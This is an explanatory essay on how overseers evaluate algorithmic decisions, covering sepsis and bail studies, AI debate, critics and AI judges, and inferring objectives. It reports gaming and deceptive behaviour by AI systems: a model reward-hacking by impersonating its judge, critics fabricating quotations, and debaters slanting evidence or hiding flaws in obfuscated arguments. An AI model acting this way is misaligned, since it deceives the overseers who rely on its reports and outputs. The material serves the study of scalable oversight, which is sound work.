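*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of this kind, examined when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving the standard vasopressor, norepinephrine. It trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31% and usually started it later than the program recommended.

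Weighted importance sampling favoured the program. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the program's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Hours in which neither would have started vasopressin also counted as matches. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the program recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the hour the program advised. The association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they changed the weights given to the program's goals.

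The study also reports an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Death was common among these patients, so the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, its square root. Inverting 0.9 gives 1.11, and the E-value is

$$1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times (1.11 - 1)} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded factor linked to both survival and agreement with the program by a ratio of 1.46 would be enough to explain the association between them. Links that strong are not unusual in intensive care. The records did not include the source of the infection, for example, or how quickly doctors dealt with it.

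*ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading AI studies, also cautions that the benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that the program makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

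In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that a randomised trial had found no benefit in mortality or other outcomes from starting vasopressin earlier. The report comes from Salt Lake City and appears to describe VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, each hospital alternated between two recommendations, to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute or to wait until it reached 0.4.

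In Kalimouttou and colleagues' data, the program typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 and the doctors at 0.37. The trial's two thresholds were further apart than these doses, so if earlier treatment saved as many lives as the records suggested, the trial should have had a good chance of showing some benefit. But it compared fixed thresholds, not the program's advice for each patient, and doctors could depart from the recommendation. The trial is therefore strong evidence against giving everyone vasopressin earlier, but weaker evidence against the program.

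The AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor also showed no clear benefit in a large trial. According to doctors' comments collected by McMaster Optimal Aging, patients given early vasopressors and restricted fluids had nearly the same outcomes as those given more fluid and later vasopressors. That trial did not test doses tailored to each patient either.

### What unrecorded information does

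Unrecorded information can make a drug that has no effect look deadly. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half look well at the bedside and half look ill.

| | Look well (10% die) | Look ill (40% die) | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 100 | 400 | 170 | 34% |
| Did not receive it | 400 | 100 | 80 | 16% |

Doctors gave the drug mostly to patients who looked ill, but the records don't include how ill each patient looked, so the drug appears to have doubled the death rate. Importance weighting doesn't correct this, because every patient's chance of receiving the drug, estimated from the records, is 50%. The doubly robust method also fails, because its outcome model and its weights both omit how ill the patients looked. Adding a million records would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

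Off-policy estimates therefore assume what Rawat calls sequential exchangeability. At every step, the choice of action must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared, once the recorded history is taken into account. Researchers can't confirm this from the records, because the records lack the information that would refute it.

The assumption is much safer when a machine made the recorded decisions. If the overseer has every input the machine used, no hidden factor influenced its choices. If the machine chose at random between options it rated about equally and logged the probabilities, the overseer can calculate the weights exactly. But if it always makes the same choice in the same situation, the records contain no examples of the alternative.

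### Outcomes that nobody sees

In bail cases, nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which records contain outcomes only for cases decided one way.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The misconduct rate among those released is 15%. If the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the other 300 had misbehaved, to 40.5%, if all of them had. A program that would release some of those 300 can't be scored on them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that these missing outcomes can also distort the accuracy figures that regulators ask for, such as those under the EU's AI Act.

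Medicine has an even harder version of this problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or the patient had another fatal condition. A program trained as though recovery had been impossible for the patients who died this way mostly learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. Its pessimistic predictions may then lead doctors to withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths seem to confirm the predictions.

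Three to five experts reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery. Shen and colleagues found that models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the other patients. Training a model to agree with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts' estimates are opinions, so they can show that two models disagree but not which one is right.

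### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) evaluated programs using differences in leniency between judges, a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Lenient judge, after removing the 100 the program rates riskiest | 800 | 85 |

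The court knows the outcome for all 900 people the lenient judge released, so it can count the cases of misconduct that remain when the program removes 100 of them from the released group. The release rate then matches the strict judge's, with 19 fewer cases of misconduct than under the strict judge.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants. It also tests the program as an addition to the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people. On its own, the program might have released some of them. The method can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

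Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied machine learning to bail records from New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut what they call crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They inferred jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that the records don't show, the jailed defendants were riskier than the released defendants they were compared with, and the estimated gains are too large. Comparisons between lenient and strict judges also favoured the algorithm, so such reasons are unlikely to explain the whole result.

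Angelova and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of 62 bail judges, but extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This lets researchers study more lenient policies, although they have to assume that the trend continues.

### Testing for systematic mistakes

Rambachan (2024) asks whether a judge's decisions could all be sensible, given that the judge may know things the records leave out. If a judge jails everyone whose risk is above some threshold and releases everyone else, then no group of released defendants should have a higher misconduct rate than a group of jailed defendants would have had if released. This holds whatever private information the judge used to assess risk.

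To apply the test, researchers need an upper limit on the risk of the jailed defendants, which they can get from other judges' cases. Suppose a judge released some defendants with long records, and 45% of them misbehaved. The same judge jailed 30% of defendants with short records. Researchers need to know whether those jailed defendants could have been even riskier than the released defendants with long records.

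1. More lenient judges released 95% of similar defendants with short records. The misconduct they saw involved 10% of the whole group.
2. Even if the remaining 5% had all misbehaved, the total would be at most 15% of the group.
3. The judge in question saw misconduct by 6% of the group among those released, which leaves at most 9% for those jailed.
4. Since the judge jailed 30% of the group, at most 9 in 30 of the jailed defendants, or 30%, would have misbehaved.

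The judge therefore released people with a 45% misconduct rate and jailed people whose rate would have been 30% at most. No private information can justify these decisions if the judge applied the same threshold to both groups. They could be justified if the judge had a reason to treat the groups differently, such as a belief that jail does more damage to people with long records. Researchers have to decide in advance which characteristics might affect a judge's priorities.

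Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may also have made many errors, but without producing a pattern that Rambachan's test can detect. The same reasoning would apply to a program that decided whom to jail.

### Randomising the advice

An experiment can avoid much of this guesswork. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment for each case. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant without it.

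The researchers still could not see how defendants facing cash bail would have behaved without it, but they did not need to. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Released without cash bail, no misconduct | Released without cash bail, misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the advice | 70% of cases | 12% of cases |
| Judge did not see it | 68% of cases | 13% of cases |

Let G be the unknown share of defendants who would behave well without cash bail. The judge imposed cash bail needlessly in G − 70% of cases with the advice and G − 68% without it. Randomisation makes G the same in both groups, so G cancels out of the difference between them. The advice reduced needless cash bail by 2 percentage points and mistaken releases by 1.

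In the actual trial, the advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The researchers also found that the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. This comparison gives only a range, because the algorithm would have released some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail.

The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the advice in one case doesn't change how the judge handles the next. The result also covers only one county and one simple scoring system. It doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a more complex algorithm could beat judges in New York.

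### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Without an experiment or random assignment, an overseer can still check whether a conclusion holds whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Suppose judges released 90% of defendants with a certain profile and 60% of those released misbehaved. That is 54% of the whole group, so the misconduct rate if all were released would be between 54% and 64%. If both kinds of error count equally, a program that releases all of them is wrong more often than one that jails all of them. If judges had released only half of the group, with the same 60% misbehaving, the range would be 30% to 80%, and the overseer could not tell from the records which program is wrong more often.

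Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to fairness. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, such as two races, and fairness by how much the groups differ in how often they receive a given decision. Their method checks whether there is any possible set of missing outcomes for which the current algorithm can't be improved on. If there is none, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

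This result is strong when it applies because it requires no assumption about why judges released some people and not others. But when too many outcomes are missing, a poor algorithm may still pass. Researchers can get an exact answer by assuming that released and jailed defendants with the same records would have behaved alike, but this again assumes that judges had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 draft describes the mathematics, and applications to real records are still in preparation.

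### From an average to one disputed decision

A program that improves outcomes on average can still make mistakes in particular cases. Suppose a program raises survival by 5 percentage points overall, with a 7-point increase for 90% of patients and a 13-point decrease for the other 10%. If the disputed patient belonged to the smaller group and the program had enough information to recognise this, its choice was a mistake ex ante, even though more patients would die if doctors replaced the program.

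The overseer can look for such a group by comparing only patients who resemble the disputed one. The regret formula requires this kind of average, but narrowing the comparison leaves fewer records. If about 70% of patients survive, the standard error of the difference between two treatments is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 patients on each, and about 14 points with 20 on each. With 20, the overseer could easily miss a loss of 13 points or see one that isn't there.

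Trying many definitions of "similar" can produce a false alarm by chance, just as testing many alternative moves can. The overseer should therefore choose the definition before looking at the outcomes or confirm the finding in another hospital's records. Even a reliable average for the right group can't show whether this patient would have lived with the other treatment, for the same reasons that limit any counterfactual about a single case.

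Unrecorded information matters more when judging one case than when judging a policy as a whole. In Meehl's example, a man's broken leg barely changes the average accuracy of a formula that predicts who will go to the movies, but it determines whether he will go. The overseer should therefore ask the people involved what they knew about the disputed case before relying on an average for cases that may match it only in the recorded facts.

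## Using AI debate and criticism to judge a decision

When past records can't settle a dispute about a decision, an overseer can ask strong AI systems to argue about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for this in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either system, then decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

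An overseer would ask whether action A was worse than action B. The debate is about the actions, so neither debater has to know how the original program reached its choice.

### One disputed dispatch

Suppose a dispatch program sends an ambulance from the north station, 13 minutes from the caller, although the south station is 9 minutes away. The overseer gives two copies of a strong AI system the records as they stood at the time of the call, and asks one to argue for the north station and the other for the south.

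The south's defender opens with the 4-minute difference in driving time. The north's defender accepts both driving times but disputes the weaker assumption that the south ambulance could have left at once. He says its crew was still restocking it, which would have added 6 minutes and brought the total to 15. The south's defender accepts the 6-minute figure but cites a log entry as evidence that the restocking ended before the call came in. The north's defender replies that the entry belongs to a different vehicle. The judge then checks the vehicle number in the log.

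If the entry is for the south ambulance, that ambulance would have arrived 4 minutes before the north one, so sending the north one was a mistake. If it isn't, the north ambulance was 2 minutes faster and the objection fails, though an ambulance from a third station might still have been better than both.

The judge checked one number and trusted the rest. That is reasonable only if a false claim about the driving times, for example, would have let the opponent win easily. If both systems overlooked the same closed road, neither would have mentioned it.

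Irving and colleagues compare AI debate to judging a move in Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is the best one, but another copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, and the two can play on until the novice only has to count the score. The game follows just one of an enormous number of possible sequences of moves, but it is good evidence about the first move if both players are strong enough to choose the sequence that tests it hardest.

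The last point in the debate also has to be something the judge can see. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about how much debate could add. Their judge is a computer program that can make only quick checks. With one adviser, it can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Write q for the question, x₀, x₂ and so on for the statements of one debater, Alice, and x₁, x₃ and so on for those of her opponent, Bob. If H is 1 when the judge rules for Alice, she can win whenever

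$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement for which, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on to the end.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test a trillion. Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 40 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

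The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last check right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. With real systems and human judges, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments have to establish whether this is true in any particular setting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

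Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where. Suppose she claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to guess which range to challenge.

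The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when an argument contains a flaw that the opposing debater can't find. Suppose Alice defends a dispatch decision with an argument made of 5,000 small claims about traffic, one of them false, and her opponent Bob can't find the false one. If the judge concludes that there is no flaw, Alice wins with a bad argument. But if the judge rejects every argument that is too long to search, Alice also loses when her argument is good. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with a similar example and notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

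One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob points to a faulty step and the judge examines only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a person judging a long contract drafted by an AI system would read a few disputed sentences.

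The method works only if such an argument exists and the debater can produce it. Alice could not write out the argument for her claim about the 600-digit number, because she would have to go through the possible factors one by one. There may also be no step-by-step argument for an action that a program chose from learned patterns.

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that part until a person can judge what remains. Alice earns a reward only if she was right about the direction, and its size depends on how far off Bob's estimate was.

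Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true but says the whole claim fails because one part must be false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

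An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to the parts and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000.

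Alice can lose even though she is right when only unstable arguments are available. Under these rules, a lost debate is a reason to distrust a decision, but not proof that it was a mistake. The theory is still changing. A July 2026 version of the proposal corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with one prover and no opponent.

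### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models argue about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and coding problems. In those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. An overseer who has all the records but can't follow the reasoning is closer to the judge in those tasks than to one who can't see the text.

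*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the statements in three turns each of up to 100 words, and the participants chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. They also tested AI models as judges, and the table gives the results for two models without an assigned belief.

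| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not much better than chance. Their confident judgements were more reliable, with 74% correct when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. The AI judges started with much higher accuracy and improved less. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, which could be due to chance, but debate gave most of the AI judges no clear benefit.

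Human judges also respond to presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI models. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

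The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not expose the trick. A live debate might have reduced the effect, but a system trained to win might find better tricks than these four.

The central claim looks weakest when an overseer most needs it to hold. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones when listeners had little confidence beforehand. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. An overseer who can't evaluate a decision unaided will usually start with little confidence. An opponent can help by pointing to something the overseer can check, like the vehicle number in the log.

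### A single critic

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five combinations of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a scale that counts right and wrong answers equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

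In the three successful combinations, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than before and rejected correct answers about as often.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one unsuccessful combination, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

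AI critics can also help human reviewers find flaws in summaries and computer code, according to earlier experiments cited by Elasky and colleagues, although the critics sometimes described problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether criticism will keep up as systems improve.

A critic can make a judge harder to fool during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to trick the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the judge's scores rose while the accuracy of the answers fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%,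 compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

The critics also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit objections to at most 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error.

### Rejecting a bad answer for the wrong reason

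In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. A critic could therefore persuade the judge to reject a wrong answer by inventing an objection. When the researchers used a weaker judge, critics routinely made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge.

Suppose the south ambulance really was ready, but the critic won by falsely claiming that the dispatch program used an old map. The verdict that the program made a mistake would be correct, but the service would replace the map and the program would keep misreading the restocking log.

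Researchers need examples with known errors to test whether a critic identifies real flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides collections of answers with errors that experts have confirmed, though the exact location of an error was sometimes ambiguous even when both the correct and flawed answers were known. An overseer who can rerun the program can also test a criticism by correcting the alleged error. If the service corrects the map and the program still sends the north ambulance, the map error does not explain the decision.

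Judges can also accept a correct answer reached by a bad method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI judges that look for shortcuts, meaning solutions that avoid the reasoning a science problem was meant to test. Of the same 300 solutions, a Gemini judge flagged 26.4%, a Claude judge 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them to solve. Such a judge would therefore help an overseer least with the decisions that are hardest to check.

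### Errors that the judge and the system share

An AI judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

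Kim and colleagues also graded some models' answers against those of other models, which served as judges. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted errors they shared. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when those answers differed from their own. An AI judge can therefore mistake a good decision for an error, as the commentators did with move 37.

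Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

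Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so an "error" may just be a reasonable minority view. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different kind of task.

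Other experiments had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and the models became less accurate when they discussed their answers. A judge with a different design may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one such judge made 83 confident errors, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of them.

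A debate between two copies of one model can miss errors that both copies make, because neither will challenge them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistency checks can miss shared errors too.

Variety among the judges may help a little. When Carro and colleagues had seven different AI judges discuss a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the judges were seven copies of the same model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. To find out how many errors the judges still share, an overseer needs cases with answers from a source other than the judges, such as an exact solution or a measured outcome.

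### A correct verdict can still mislead

A debater can prove its point with evidence chosen to influence the judge's view of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and many pieces of evidence would prove it. The debater arguing that it is unsafe picks those that also suggest the owner neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also blame the owner, even though the debate was only about whether the bridge was safe.

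Holland and colleagues show mathematically how this could happen in a form of doubly efficient debate. At each step, the debater states a probability, which the opponent can challenge if it is clearly wrong. The debater shifts every probability in the same direction, by too little to justify a challenge. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but many shifts together can reveal a substantial amount about the hidden question without much effect on who wins.

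A partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a series of steps. Checking 100 steps together can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest shift that checking one step can detect, but the judge has more to examine. The result is theoretical, and the remedy covers only steady shifts. In the dispatch debate, the evidence about restocking might make the south crew look slow, but the overseer should treat the verdict as an answer only about the two ambulances and look into the crew's work separately.

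### How far overseers use these methods

AI models already judge a lot of other models' work, and Kohli calls this a standard method of evaluation. Debate is much less established. The experiments described here used puzzles, programming contests, mathematics, factual claims and detective stories, all with known answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their training result as an encouraging early step and leave tasks without checkable answers to future work.

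Elasky and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement with one answer, one independent critique and one judge. They recommend first testing whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. An ambulance service could do this with 200 old disputes that later evidence settled. Suppose the judge alone is right in 70% of them. If the critic alone is right in 85% and the judge with the critic's help in 83%, the critique is worth having. If the critic is right in 85% but the judge stays at 70% with its help, the service needs a judge that makes better use of criticism. If the critic alone is right in only 71%, it has almost nothing to add to the judge's own assessment.

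## Telling a mistake from a different objective

A judge in a debate may establish that one action was worse than another by the overseer's objective, but that doesn't explain why the program chose the worse one. It may have made a mistake in pursuing the overseer's objective, or it may have been competently pursuing a different one. A better map or more computing time may help in the first case, but in the second it would only make the program better at pursuing the wrong objective.

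Suppose a dispatch program has to send a patient to one of two hospitals. Northgate is 10 minutes away, but ambulance crews there usually wait 40 minutes to hand over a patient. Southgate is 16 minutes away, and the wait is 5 minutes. The program chooses Southgate. If the objective is to get the patient to a hospital quickly, the regret is 6 minutes. If the objective is to free the ambulance for the next call, the regret is zero, because Southgate takes 21 minutes in total and Northgate takes 50. An ambulance service might reasonably want either, and one trip doesn't show which objective the program was using.

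### Why behaviour alone can't separate aims from competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that knowing what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to tell whether it made a mistake or had a different objective. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to people watching a machine.

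They describe an agent by two hidden parts, an objective R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the objective into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Every planner has an opposite, −p, which treats any objective the way p treats its negative. Reversing both parts therefore changes nothing:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A system that perfectly maximises a goal thus behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite goal. With the two hospitals and an objective based only on journey time, there are four combinations.

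| Program's objective | How it chooses | Choice | Regret by its own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short journeys | Takes the best option | Northgate | 0 |
| Short journeys | Takes the worst option | Southgate | 6 minutes |
| Long journeys | Takes the best option | Southgate | 0 |
| Long journeys | Takes the worst option | Northgate | 6 minutes |

An overseer who sees the program choose Southgate can rule out the first and last rows. Watching more trips won't show which of the other two rows applies, because both lead to the same choice every time. Yet judged by the program's own objective, every decision is a mistake in one of those rows and none is in the other.

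If a program always picks the longest journey, its objective could be long journeys, or it could be short journeys with a planner that always picks the worst option. The second explanation sounds absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the objective adds little more than two minus signs to that program, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

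Some of the simplest explanations of a program's behavior are useless. In one, the program has an objective that scores 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, so it can never make a mistake. In another, it has no objective, just a fixed habit of acting as it does.

The explanation a person would find reasonable is probably longer. "Its objective is short journeys, but it underestimates Friday traffic" is incomplete until someone adds by how much and on which roads. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture. Their measure of length also depends on the computer language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation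 is a single symbol, but choosing that language would mean deciding in advance which explanation to favour.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, people can use either one. Objectives are different because people act on them. An engineer who thinks the program is bad at finding short journeys will try to improve its search, while one who thinks its objective is long journeys will try to change that objective.

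### Assumptions and tests that narrow the choice

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. An overseer who makes such an assumption can learn much more from behaviour.

A common one is noisy rationality, which means that an agent usually picks better options but sometimes slips. If V(a) is the value of action a by the agent's objective, the probability of choosing it is

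$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}$$

Here β is zero or more, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under this assumption, a program whose objective is short journeys would choose the slower hospital at most half the time. If it chooses the slower hospital on 95 of 100 similar trips, it almost certainly has a different objective.

The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If the program's map wrongly shows a long diversion on the road to Northgate, the program will choose Southgate every time, even though its objective is still to keep journeys short. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes make this kind of inference inaccurate.

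The overseer of a machine can usually look at more than its behaviour, because engineers know what score they trained it to maximise. DeepMind could explain AlphaGo's slack-looking endgame moves because it had trained the program to win, regardless of the margin. But a program can learn to pursue something that coincided with a high score during training, so the training record is strong evidence of its objective but doesn't prove it.

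The overseer can also rerun the program with different stakes. Suppose Southgate always frees the ambulance 30 minutes sooner, and the overseer gradually increases the extra journey time from 2 minutes to 30:

- If the program wants short journeys but makes random slips, it should choose Southgate less often as the extra time grows.
- If it weighs both goals, it should switch to Northgate at some point. A switch at 10 extra minutes would mean that it treats one minute of the patient's journey as worth three minutes of ambulance time. The service can then decide whether it accepts that trade.
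- If it chooses Southgate throughout, it may care only about freeing the ambulance, or it may have the faulty map. Correcting the map and repeating the test would separate these two.

These readings all assume that the program is optimizing for its own objective. Without that assumption, the opposite of each reading fits the results equally well.

Another clue is whether the mistakes lean one way. Suppose a review finds 40 trips to the wrong hospital, 36 of them to hospitals owned by one company. If each wrong trip were equally likely to go to that company's hospitals or to others, the company would receive 36 or more by chance less than once in ten million reviews. Random errors therefore don't explain the pattern, but either an outdated map or a preference for the company could. Rambachan's test for systematic mistakes by bail judges has a similar limit, because researchers have to assume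 which characteristics might affect a judge's priorities.

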